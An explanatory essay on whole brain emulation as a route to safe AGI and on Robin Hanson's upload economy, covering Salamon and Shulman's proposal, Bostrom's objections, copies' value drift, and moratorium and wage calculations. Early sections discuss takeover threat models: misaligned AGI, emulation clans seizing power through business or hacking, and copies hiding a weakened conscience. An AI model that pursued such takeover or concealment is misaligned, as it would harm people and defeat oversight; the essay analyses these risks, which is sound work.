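An emulation would cost far more to run than a language model, so a buyer would have to need something that only a particular person can supply. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that trustworthiness is one such quality. They worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, may have goals that are incompatible with human survival. They hope that copies of trustworthy people could help build it safely.

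### What Salamon and Shulman proposed

In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon presented the idea, which she had worked out with Carl Shulman. She argued that designers would find it very hard to give a powerful AI goals that keep people alive and well. An emulation would start with a person's goals, she said, which makes it "a relatively known quantity". She showed a slide of soldiers marching as a reminder that known quantities can be dangerous too.

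She also expected emulations to provide more time for work on safety. In the race for the atomic bomb, the United States was about four years ahead of the next country. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first and ran its emulations a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 years of working time to design safety measures. Computers would also seem to them to improve more slowly, so they could keep better track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. At five times human speed, which is already optimistic for present chips, they would have only twenty years.

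Salamon did not think that a world of emulations would last. Emulated researchers could design AGI sooner than biological ones, unless they stopped the research permanently. They could also try variations on their own brains and copy whatever worked. A single clan might take over through business or hacking, or long competition might erode human values once employers could produce job skills without the rest of a mind. She therefore asked whether a period of emulation would make a controlled transition to superhuman AI more likely, compared with totalitarianism, extinction or an uncontrolled transition, and thought it probably would.

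She was least certain that anyone could make emulation arrive before engineered AI. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three would also speed up the development of AI modelled loosely on the brain.

### Two transitions instead of one

Nick Bostrom was less hopeful about the proposal in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, lists three supposed advantages of emulation and his doubts about each. The first is that people know how human minds perform. They don't know how modified ones would, though, and designers could build an AI to be understandable. The second is that emulations might inherit human values, but this could require a more exact copy than an employer would need, and humans are often not very nice. The third is that emulation might make the rise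 of machine intelligence slower and easier to manage, but a slower rise gives more groups time to compete, which Bostrom thought was probably bad.

Even if emulation went well, a second transition to AGI might follow. Bostrom expected it to be less explosive than a direct transition, because the world would already contain many fast minds and the AI would not be as far ahead of the minds trying to control it. The leading emulation group might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference. But people would have to survive two transitions, and he could not say whether the total risk would be lower. He thought promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI directly and worries less about the second transition and brain-inspired AI.

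Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI uses some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that efforts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude copy of a person. He compared building AI this way to copying a classmate's exam answers, since the builders could succeed without understanding what they had built. He preferred AI whose behaviour mathematicians could prove theorems about. In a 2017 comparison of the three routes' safety, Eth likewise described neuromorphic AI as messier than AI built from scratch. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because the developers of today's leading AI don't understand how it works either, and they built it with little help from neuroscience.

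Bostrom worries about which technology comes first. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked how the order of research would affect emulation itself. They concluded that developing emulation sooner is probably safer, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the software arrived decades after the hardware was ready, the first emulation might be copied millions of times almost at once. More tentatively, they suggested scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since the world would then start with a larger population of emulations.

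They also thought that much depends on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe, and open research and open-source software would make it safer. If processing time is easy to steal, an emulation could run on other people's computers instead of buying its own. Emulation is then more likely to upset the balance between countries, and openness may make matters worse.

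### Would a copied person stay trustworthy?

Small chemical changes can alter a person's character. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how they think. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that a team could upload someone it trusts and get someone "effectively drunk or insane".

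A team would notice if a copy spoke incoherently, but subtler damage is more worrying because the abilities needed for a job may be easier to copy than kindness. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the same series of notes, mentions copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other ways. An employer would soon notice if an emulated accountant could not add, but might not notice a weakened conscience until the accountant had a chance to steal.

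Defenders can answer that a team would test its copies before trusting them. It could pause a copy, put it through hundreds of staged temptations and ask old friends whether they recognised the person. These tests would catch some faults, but the McGovern Institute at MIT reports that scientists have not agreed on what counts as "good enough". The tests would also have to run for months, because a small error in the update rules might take that long to change a copy's character.

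A perfect copy might change as well. It would wake without its old body, perhaps think faster than everyone it knew, and possibly hold more power than any person has held. The 2026 memo expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy under these conditions. Making it much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention than giving it a drug, and Salamon herself warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

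The team could leave its emulations unedited and restart each one from a saved state before it drifted. Salamon suggested saving a copy at its most productive moment and returning to it later, though she joked that Big Brother could do the same. Restarting erases everything the copy has learned since the save, so a researcher whom the team resets every month can't gain two years of experience. Letting the researcher work for two years without a reset would preserve that experience but also give the researcher two years in which to change.

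Even if an emulation never changes, its human values don't guarantee that it is safe, since tyrants had human values too. Whether those values are good enough depends on the alternative. The memo argues that developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have spent far more effort on testing it and aligning it (giving it the goals they intend). However, people have long experience of judging one another and none of judging a new kind of AI, and developers can still see only part of what happens inside language models.

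Developers have little need for expensive emulations if they can make engineered AI reliably safe, so the choice between the two matters most if they can't. In that case, emulations will help only if everyone holds back the unsafe AI until the emulations are ready.

A more modest proposal is to study an emulation to learn what human values are. But, as the memo notes, researchers can already interview living people without killing them, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing.

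### Whom to copy first

Salamon counted the long lead as an advantage, but it is also a reason to worry about who gets it. A project that used a thousand fast copies of one person as workers would give that person's opinions and blind spots enormous influence.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, proposed rules for choosing whom to emulate. They would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65 who gave informed consent, and would prefer a competent researcher who had been happy for a long time, disliked conflict and cared more about other people than about power. They suggested a training period modeled on NASA's selection of the first American astronauts, in which the project would get to know the candidates and the candidates could reconsider. They rejected a popular election. They would exclude everyone who worked on the emulation, and their families, following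 the Human Genome Project, which did not let its laboratory staff donate DNA.

The last rule is sensible because it would stop a founder from choosing himself. The personality criteria are much weaker because an ambitious candidate would know which answers to give. None of the rules would bind a government or company that didn't accept them and was racing to be first.

Feygin and colleagues also seem to assume that the donor survives, since they worry that opponents of artificial life might attack the person whose brain the project had copied. With any scanning method now foreseeable, that person would already be dead. A project would therefore be asking a happy, healthy researcher to die, and it might find that most of its volunteers were terminally ill or unusually eager to live as software. It could copy several people so that no single clan dominated, but it would then need several such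 volunteers and enough computers to run them all.

### Does the research speed up AI?

The harshest criticism of the proposal concerns partial success. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful. But it argues that the research does harm until it is nearly finished, and that it will probably stall before then. On this view, scientists will learn to model some kinds of neuron, some brain regions and some forms of learning years before the rest, and AI companies will be better placed than anyone to use each partial success.

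Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg were less troubled by this worry. They concluded, according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, that emulation research may not help AI research very much, because copying a brain need not depend on understanding its algorithms. The article itself argues that nobody could succeed by copying alone, because researchers would have to test small models along the way and use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. It adds that a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one.

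Research on the fly brain gives some support to each side. Shiu's team predicted what some neurons do without already knowing their function, which is how Koene and Sandberg expect emulation to work. But a human emulation also needs update rules. AI developers would probably like to take these from the brain more than anything else, since a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use.

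An alignment researcher who commented on the article agreed with much of it but defended one kind of project, mapping a whole brain's connections. He thinks that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, so smaller studies already reveal most of what a large map would show about it. He attributes human drives such as loneliness and compassion to a few thousand small, unusual groups of neurons outside the cortex, and laboratories carefully study only about ten more each year. A map could show which groups matter most, and so might help people design an AI that cares about others. The author replied that the article is mainly about projects that aim at a full emulation.

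By contrast, the 2026 memo's author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The estimate multiplies two numbers:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 of a year, or 0.8 days

The first number is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. The author chose 3 per cent after reviewing the main advances in deep learning and finding few that owed much to the brain. The second is $100 million as a share of annual worldwide spending on the relevant neuroscience, estimated at $1 billion to $2 billion. Less generous guesses give a result of 0.2 days, and more generous ones give 4 days. The higher figure is enough to allow for a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience will make a discovery worth five years of AI progress.

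The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The estimate is an average that treats every dollar spent on neuroscience as equally helpful to AI, and it relies on a period when neuroscientists knew little that AI developers could use. According to the article, this history is irrelevant because the danger comes when a project gets close to success. If one $100 million project had a 5 per cent chance of finding a learning rule that brought AGI forward by five years, the expected speed-up would be three months. The search for such a rule has already begun. The article reports that a company called Flourish has raised $500 million and that one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

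So spreading $100 million over ordinary laboratories would probably do little harm, but it would also do little to produce an emulation. Someone who expects that money to achieve a breakthrough in emulation can't also rely on the one-day estimate.

### The moratorium calculation

The memo predicts that AGI will arrive before emulation and that AI will help build the first emulations, an order Salamon had also mentioned. Emulations would then come too late to matter unless governments stopped further AI development while somebody built them. The memo calculates how much spending $100 million in advance would improve the chance of finishing the emulations before such a moratorium collapsed.

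Let h be the chance that the moratorium collapses in any given month, T the number of months it takes to build an emulation, and Δ the number of months that the earlier spending saves. The chance that the moratorium lasts T months is e^(−hT). The spending makes a difference only if the collapse comes in the short interval of length Δ between the earlier finish and the later one. For a small Δ, the chance of that is about

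V = hΔe^(−hT)

If h is tiny, the moratorium will almost certainly last long enough anyway. If h is large, it will almost certainly collapse too soon even with the head start. V is greatest in between, at h = 1/T, when the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the building takes. Putting this into the formula gives Δ/(eT). With 12 months of building and 0.3 months saved, the result is

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) = 0.0092, or about 0.9 per cent

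In other words, the chance of finishing in time rises from 36.8 to 37.7 per cent. The same formula gives these results for other moratoriums:

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7 points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 2 years | 61% | 0.8 points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 points |

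The author reduces 0.9 to 0.3 per cent because nobody could time the spending to suit the best case. This reduction seems slightly too large, since the gain in the table stays above 0.3 points for any average length between about four months and seven years. But a smaller reduction could at most triple the result.

Three guesses then shrink the benefit much more. The author gives emulations a 10 per cent chance of being useful for safety at all, and world politics a 10 per cent chance of allowing a moratorium if they are. If both hold and the emulations arrive in time, the author supposes that they cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything gives

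0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

The author's figures imply that spending $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million, $10 million by half as much, and $1 billion by less than twice as much. On these figures, $10 million might be worth spending. The field has fewer than 500 people and could not use $1 billion quickly.

A defender of the proposal could dispute the two 10 per cent probabilities, which are little more than guesses. Raising both to 30 per cent would make the benefit nine times as large.

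The estimate of 0.3 months saved is also debatable. If AGI is ten years away, the author expects the whole field to spend $600 million before then and to shorten the later work by two months. The author credits $100 million of spending with about 15 per cent of that saving, or 0.3 months. The total saving is small because the slowest step is working out the update rules, and the author thinks people can't do much of this without very capable AI. A defender might reply that laboratories could already grow neurons and measure how they learn. If such work saved six months instead of two, the share for $100 million would be 0.9 months and the greatest possible gain would be about 2.8 per cent.

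The 12-month building time also assumes that the moratorium lets people use the powerful AI that already exists. A stricter moratorium might forbid that and leave scientists to finish without its help. If the work then took 20 years and the early spending saved one of them, the gain could reach 1.8 per cent, but only if the moratorium lasted for decades. But the formula counts success once the emulation starts running, although it would still have to do its safety research. If that took another year, the greatest gain would fall by half.

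The memo calls a one-day speed-up negligible, but the benefit is also tiny, so the two are worth comparing. If delaying AGI by a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the harm from losing 0.8 days outweighs the benefit of the head start. Many people who worry about AI would expect a year's delay to lower the risk by much more than that. On these figures, they should oppose the spending even if they reject the article's more pessimistic view of partial emulations.

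### What advocates now say emulation is for

Some advocates still make the safety argument. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) presented emulation as a way to get software intelligence aligned with people because it comes from human brains. The announcement of the *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), which Sandberg co-hosted, noted that more people expected AGI soon and that some of them were therefore asking whether work on emulation could be sped up enough to reduce the danger.

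Eon, the company behind the virtual fly, lists both Sandberg and Hanson as advisers on its homepage, *Upload the Human*, which calls the technology the most important in human history. According to the mission statement in M2now's *Flies In The Machine*, Eon wants to produce the world's largest connectome and most faithful emulation, starting with a complete mouse brain and preparing the way for a human one. The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate the mouse brain within two years, sooner than even Schons's optimistic forecast.

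Schons has moved further from the older argument. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that the speed of AI development has made him less sure of one of his earlier assumptions about emulation's uses, and he now stresses its value to science. Researchers could use emulations to study how nature solves computational problems, and could try some experiments, for example in mental health research, on a computer before trying them on living brains. These uses would still be valuable if AGI came first, and a mouse emulation would be enough for many of them.

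## Hanson's 1994 upload economy and the fall of wages

A safety project or a drug company might need only a few emulations. Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* is mainly about what happens when there are millions. Hanson argued that cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of keeping an emulation running, and that people willing to live on such wages would soon make up most of the population. The essay is informal, but its central argument needs five premises:

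1. Human labour is still valuable. Computers make people more productive but can't replace them, so output drops substantially if people work less.
2. Scientists learn to copy a brain before anyone can design an equally capable intelligence.
3. Making and running a copy costs much less than a worker with the same skills earns.
4. A few capable people accept copies of themselves who will earn little more than their upkeep, and there are enough of these people that they can't conspire to keep pay high.
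5. Nobody forcibly stops them.

If all five hold, copies will enter a trade until its wage is close to the lowest that any one of these people will accept.

The first premise allows for very good software. Hanson imagined workers using computer agents and other aids that would achieve far less without a human brain in charge. He contrasted this with a world of loyal human-level AIs. He compared having such AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any point in working.

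The third premise is far from true today. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour, running one emulation for a year would cost $350 million. The argument applies only once that cost has fallen by a factor of many thousands.

### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't especially want more people like herself around, and she would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body and still be glad to exist.

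An uploaded lawyer who copies herself gains a competitor, but this would barely lower her own pay. Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not Hanson's, that 10,000 lawyers each earn $200,000 a year and that a copy's upkeep is $20,000 a year. Suppose also that demand for lawyers has an elasticity of 1.5, meaning that when their price falls by 1 per cent, clients hire about 1.5 per cent more of them. One extra lawyer then lowers everyone's pay by about $13 a year. The original loses that $13, while the copy earns about $180,000 more than its upkeep. The other lawyers together lose about $133,000 a year, but she does not need their consent to make the copy.

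She can repeat this reasoning for each further copy. Even if the other 9,999 lawyers all refuse to be copied, her copies can fill any number of jobs. A few emulations who accept low pay can therefore set the wage for the whole trade, whereas a few ordinary workers who did so would hardly affect it, because each can take only one job.

### When total pay rises

Copying continues until the wage reaches $20,000. If ε is the elasticity of demand and w the wage, the number of lawyers whom clients will hire is

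N = 10,000 × (200,000 / w)^ε

and their total pay is N × w, which starts at $2.0 billion. At a wage of $20,000, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand | Lawyers | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32,000 | $0.63 billion |
| 1 | 100,000 | $2.0 billion |
| 1.5 | 316,000 | $6.3 billion |

The wage falls by nine-tenths in every row. Total pay rises only if clients buy more than ten times as much legal work at a tenth of the price, which requires an elasticity above 1. They might, since many people sign leases and employment contracts that no lawyer has read for them, and would pay for advice if it were cheap. But cheaper lawyers won't lead a company that signs forty contracts a year to sign four hundred.

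Hanson has claimed that total pay would rise across the economy. In the discussion after his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he said that the population would grow much faster than wages fell. That amounts to saying that the elasticity of demand for labour in general is above 1.

A formal model supports him, though partly because of the equation he chose. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output Y is

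Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and training. L includes both people and any machines that can fully replace them. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is αY/L. Hanson sets α at 0.25. If the other inputs stay fixed, the wage is then proportional to L^(−0.75), and the elasticity of demand for labour is 1/0.75, or 1.33. If investors also add factories and equipment for the new workers to use, it rises to about 2.

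Total pay therefore rises in both cases, because workers in this equation always receive the same fraction of output, so their total pay rises whenever output does. But if the economy depended heavily on something nobody could produce more of, such as land, extra workers might add much less, and total pay could fall.

The model also links wages to the price of computers. Investors can buy ordinary computers or the hardware for more emulations, and they keep buying whichever earns more until the returns are equal. If interest rates are steady and computer prices halve every two years, wages do too.

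Higher total pay would not make the copies better off. In the lawyers' case, an elasticity of 1.5 triples total pay to $6.3 billion, but the wage is $20,000, all of which goes on upkeep. The original 10,000 lawyers together lose $1.8 billion a year, and their clients save the same amount on the work they were already buying.

Hanson expected the fall in wages to spread to trades that no emulation yet knew. Copies would borrow money to learn such a trade if the pay covered their minimum and the cost of training, so copies who could not find work in law would move into accounting or engineering. Employers would also buy fewer computer aids for each worker, since hiring another copy might cost less.

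Hanson described two points at which wages might stop falling. The first is where hardly any capable emulation thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. The second is true subsistence, where a poorer life would make copies so much less productive that they couldn't earn enough to pay for it.

### Which values spread

Hanson accepted that few people who would make productive uploads are willing to work for subsistence wages. He expected wages to fall that far anyway, because the few who are willing would multiply.

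Suppose that one of the 10,000 lawyers is willing to be copied at any wage down to $20,000 and that the others refuse below $50,000. With an elasticity of 1.5, the wage falls to $50,000 when there are 80,000 lawyers. After that, every new lawyer is a copy of the one who is still willing. When the wage falls to $20,000, there are 316,000 lawyers, and at least 236,000 of them, or about three-quarters, are her copies. Most lawyers now think life is worth living on less than $50,000, a view that only one of the original 10,000 held, although nobody has changed their mind.

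Natural selection has always worked this way, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. If all the children stayed and had equally large families, their numbers would grow 4.5-fold per generation, or about 400-fold in four generations. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less. At three days per doubling, it would grow about 500-fold in 27 days, if factories could build the computers that fast. Copying also passes on opinions much more accurately than upbringing does, because a copy starts with every opinion its original held, while a Hutterite child can grow up to reject the community's views on family size.

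Lenders would speed up selection further by looking for candidates likely to repay instead of waiting for unsuitable clans to fail. Hanson thought these candidates would be capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values. A lender might also try to alter copies' values by the trial and error described earlier, perhaps even with torture. Hanson did not advocate this, but he expected somebody to do it if it worked. He suspected it would be unnecessary, since ordinary people already differ so much.

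New copies of an upload are identical, so selection cannot favor one over another. Once a few clans of copies dominated, values could change only as fast as copies grew apart through age and hardship. Hanson still thought the change might be very fast, partly because a member of a million-copy family should try harder to be different, including in its values.

Because copies cost money, Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour the clans whose choices earn the best long-term return, not those that copy most or live most cheaply. A clan that dislikes copying leaves profitable jobs to others, while one that copies itself for company grows quickly but has to support members who earn less than they cost. Living too cheaply can also lose money. If a copy gives up $1,000 worth of rest and then does $3,000 less work, its clan would do better to let it rest. Hanson counted useful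 leisure as an investment and expected selection to remove only the "frills" that don't pay for themselves.

Bostrom accepts Hanson's mechanism and asks whether humour, love, games, art or friendship would still be useful in such an economy. He calls one possible result "All-Work-And-No-Fun". The workers might be conscious and do nothing but dull, intense labour to improve some measure of output by a tiny fraction. People who kept their hobbies might survive, but as a shrinking part of the population with a shrinking share of its wealth. Hanson likewise told readers who did not want many copies of themselves to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". He thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change, and that children would be a poor investment because an adult copy could start work at once.

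Bostrom's prediction depends on how much rest, friendship and play a human brain needs to work well, as well as on selection. A faithful copy would have the same needs, and employers could meet them cheaply in virtual reality. The prediction becomes more plausible if engineers learn to remove those needs, which would end the period Hanson was describing.

### When a copy ends

Hanson also expected selection to change attitudes to risk and death. In a note to the essay, he suggests it would favour people who care about average returns in the long run but value short-term gains roughly by their logarithm, treating equal percentage gains as equally good. For example, a bet might triple the stake half the time and otherwise lose it. A clan that stakes everything ten times in a row has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left. If it stakes a quarter of its wealth each time and wins five of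 the ten bets, it ends up 80 per cent richer.

A clan that is careful with its total wealth can take large risks with individual copies. Suppose that a year's work on a new business costs $20,000 in upkeep and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $500,000. A clan that makes 100 copies to try 100 such businesses spends $2 million and can expect to earn $5 million. About 90 of the copies run out of money, and their lenders or landlords evict them from their hardware. The clan can profit this way only if its members accept these evictions.

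Hanson wrote that many people would regard such an eviction as death. Others might think it hardly worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their memories since the last copy. He expected selection to favour the second group. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* says it hardly matters whether the second group is right, because at least some emulations will think this way and volunteer for jobs that end in deletion, and the others will fall behind economically.

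This reply is sound if the question is who will get the jobs, but the comparison with a party is weaker as a reason to agree. Someone who forgets a party is still alive the next morning, whereas when a copy ends, the person who continues is a very similar one who never had the copy's experiences. The difference matters more the longer the copy has existed. A copy that ends after an hour loses an hour, while one that has spent two years on a failed business may also lose friends its original has never met.

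The original's consent doesn't guarantee what the copy will do at the end, either. A comment in *Superintelligence 18*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to copying with hardly any assurances about what happens to the copies. They would be easy to recruit but bad at the job, because each copy would also be an egoist and would care a great deal about its own survival. Clans of people who regard their copies as themselves should give lenders less trouble, though nobody can test this without emulations.

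### Could anything hold wages up?

Lenders might refuse to fund copies that could default. Hanson suggested that they could stop lending to a whole family if one member defaulted on purpose, or lend to the family jointly, if the law allowed it. Defaults would raise the cost of copying but might not prevent it. If $12,000 of a copy's $20,000 upkeep goes to repay a loan and a quarter of the copies pay nothing, the lender must charge the others $16,000 each. Wages then stop falling at $24,000 rather than $20,000. A law against evicting copies for debt might matter more, because lenders could not repossess their hardware.

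But emulations could also pay for copies from their own savings. At the start, an emulated lawyer who earns $200,000 and lives on $20,000 saves enough in a year to support nine copies for the next year. If every copy does the same, there are ten of them after one year, a hundred after two and more than 9,000 after four. Strict limits on lending would therefore delay the fall in wages by a few years.

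Collusion could keep wages higher for longer. If one clan supplied every lawyer, it would stop copying sooner, because each new copy would lower the pay of all the others. The economist Bryan Caplan made the same point about AI in an exam answer quoted in *Bryan Caplan on the economics of Star Trek replicators* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It). He supposed that one company held the patent on a free, perfect substitute for human labour. While the patent lasted, the company would limit the number of AIs, so human wages would fall but not to zero.

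With an elasticity of 1.5, clans of equal size and ability that each choose their own numbers, taking the others' numbers as given, would reach these wages:

| Clans | Wage | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | 61,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | 172,000 |
| 5 | $23,000 | 255,000 |
| 10 | $21,000 | 285,000 |

Even a clan with no rivals would let the wage fall by 70 per cent, because it earns more from many cheap lawyers than from a few expensive ones. Competition from a second clan would remove most of the remaining wage above upkeep. Hanson's fourth premise requires only enough willing people that they can't conspire, and if they compete in this way, two are nearly enough. In his 2012 talk, he added that some people would be "open source", letting anyone who paid for the hardware copy them and put them to work. Employers would then pay other emulations extra only for being better than the free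 ones.

A clan also has to control its own members. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that a copy facing deletion would work for less than its clan demanded, and that one such deserter could multiply and destroy the clan's profits. The reply, evidently from Hanson, was that clans pay for training and marketing in return for a contractual share of wages, and that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt. This explains why wages must cover the cost of training if anyone is to pay for it, but not how a clan would stop a deserter who already has the training and can sell it cheaply. The clan would need courts, or computer owners who refuse to run runaway copies.

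The cost of training matters most in specialities that need few workers. Suppose training an emulation in some speciality costs $10 million and each of its copies works for five years. To repay the cost, each copy must earn $200 a year above its upkeep if there are 10,000 copies, but $200,000 a year if there are only ten. Wages could therefore stay high in rare specialities, although the extra money would go to whoever had paid for the training.

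Employers might also want different kinds of people. Hanson conceded that a large family of copies would be at a disadvantage in creative work, because too many of them would think alike. He thought contract law might favour copies, since thousands of identical lawyers could share one reputation. But clients might object if copies of the same lawyer advised both sides of a contract. If the original lawyer had misunderstood a rule, 300,000 copies could repeat the mistake in their contracts. Clients would therefore have good reasons to want several clans. This would protect variety more than wages, since five clans are enough to bring wages almost down to the cost of upkeep.

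Ability also matters. Suppose one lawyer does twice as much work in a year as the others, for the same upkeep. Her clan would keep copying her until each copy earned only $20,000 a year. The others' work would then be worth $10,000 a year, too little to pay for their hardware, even if they were willing to live cheaply.

### Laws and owners

A government could limit copying or set a minimum wage. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times the unregulated level, because the further a law pushes wages up, the more people gain by evading it. Hughes replied that people already evade minimum-wage laws, and that governments should improve enforcement. Hanson then supposed that an upload's hardware costs $1 a year and its legal minimum wage is $100.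 A founder who needs 10,000 workers could hire them legally for $1 million a year, or run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him.

By Hanson's tenfold rule of thumb, a determined government might prevent the lawyers' wages from falling at all, because ten times their unregulated wage is $200,000, which is what they earned before anyone copied them. His own example was so bleak because he had assumed that an upload costs $1 a year. If emulations need more hardware, there is less to gain from cheating and thousands of copies are harder to hide. Clients could still hire lawyers in a country without the law, though, and both men agreed that only global governance could prevent that.

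Caplan disputes the premise that copies would consent. He expects a large majority of emulations to be effectively slaves, because most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard them as human. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* quotes him as saying that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, he says that people would copy the most "robot-like" candidates, so at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's later book would be wrong. Hanson replies there that rapid population growth would push wages down whatever the copies were like.

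Hanson is right about wages even if copies are owned. An owner would keep making copies as long as each one earned more than its upkeep, whether or not it thought its life worth living. If owners competed, the price of a copy's work would therefore fall at least as far as it would with free copies. But Caplan's objection weakens Hanson's account of values, because owners would select for obedience, while Hanson expected selection to favour clans that invest well for themselves. Much would depend on who controlled a copy's pain, actions and income. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* treats control over each as a separate right, and a slave's owner usually has all three. A lender who takes part of a copy's wages controls some of its income. If the lender can also delete the copy for refusing a job, the arrangement is not very different from slavery.

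### Machines that cost less

The first two premises now look weakest. In a note to the 1994 essay, Hanson allowed that the hardware of the time might already be good enough for a slow AI with little to do with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". Language models can now draft a legal memo for less than a dollar. If a machine could do a lawyer's work for $2,000 a year, competition would push the price of that work towards $2,000, and nobody would copy an emulation that cost $20,000 to run.

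Hanson expected cheap human-level AI to end the upload era, but his wage argument would still hold, because it depends on workers being cheap to copy. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) already described the formal model as covering "uploads or AIs". Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies almost the same equation to engineered AI. In that equation, more workers lower the wage, while better technology and more capital raise it, so the outcome depends on whether the number of workers grows faster than technology and capital. Hanson's argument about the selection of values would not carry over in the same way, because it relies on people deciding whether to be copied.

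Hanson's formal model allows for jobs that only humans can do, for example because clients gain status from being served by a real person. If such jobs keep a constant share of total output, their wages rise as the economy grows. Emulations might not benefit, because a client who insists on a human lawyer could well refuse an emulated one.

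## The society described in The Age of Em

Hanson's 1994 essay was mainly about wages. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he tries to describe the whole society that cheap copying would produce, from its cooling pipes to its swear words. He calls its inhabitants ems, short for emulations.

Hanson assumes that firms can copy human brains cheaply and run the copies at different speeds, but can't reorganise them beyond a few small "tweaks". He then applies standard results from physics, computer science, economics and psychology, and combines the answers into one consistent scenario. Where those results don't determine a number, he picks the most likely value or a simple one. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, because economists predict those best.

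His treatment of fatigue is typical. According to Slate Star Codex, he cites findings that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute during work and recovers by 1 per cent a minute during rest. Workers therefore need to rest for about a tenth of the day, with a break about once an hour. He concludes that employers will design many ems' tasks to last about an hour.

Each step may be sound, but the uncertainty adds up. A prediction that relies on ten steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right, has about a 35 per cent chance of being right. Hanson himself expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent overall. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that a scenario deserves a book if it has even a 1 per cent chance of happening.

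### Fast minds in hot cities

The typical em runs a thousand times faster than a person, which would require very different hardware from today's chips. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. An hour of thought, as the em experiences it, then costs the same at any speed, so employers can choose whichever speed suits the job.

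Hanson's typical em speed, a thousand times human speed, is a compromise. He expects the economy to double every month, so an em at human speed would see its job change long before its career ended. At a thousand times human speed, an em would experience 83 years in a month, long enough for a whole career. But much faster ems would have trouble talking to the rest of their city.

The trouble comes from the speed of light. People take about a tenth of a second to react, so two of them can share a virtual room comfortably if a signal can travel between their computers and back in that time. For ems running at N times human speed, the greatest distance is

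300,000 km per second × 0.1 seconds / 2N = 15,000 km / N

| Speed compared with a person | Greatest distance for a virtual meeting | Time on the clock for one year of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 year |
| 16 | 940 km | 23 days |
| 256 | 59 km | 34 hours |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 9 hours |
| 16 million | 1 metre | 2 seconds |

Ems would therefore crowd into a few very large cities. Traffic congestion limits the size of human cities, but most ems would work in virtual offices and "travel" by sending signals. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Bryan Caplan asks why virtual beings would need to live near one another. The table shows a good reason for fast ems to do so, but slow ems could meet across most of the planet, so much of the case for giant cities would disappear if ems ran at human speed.

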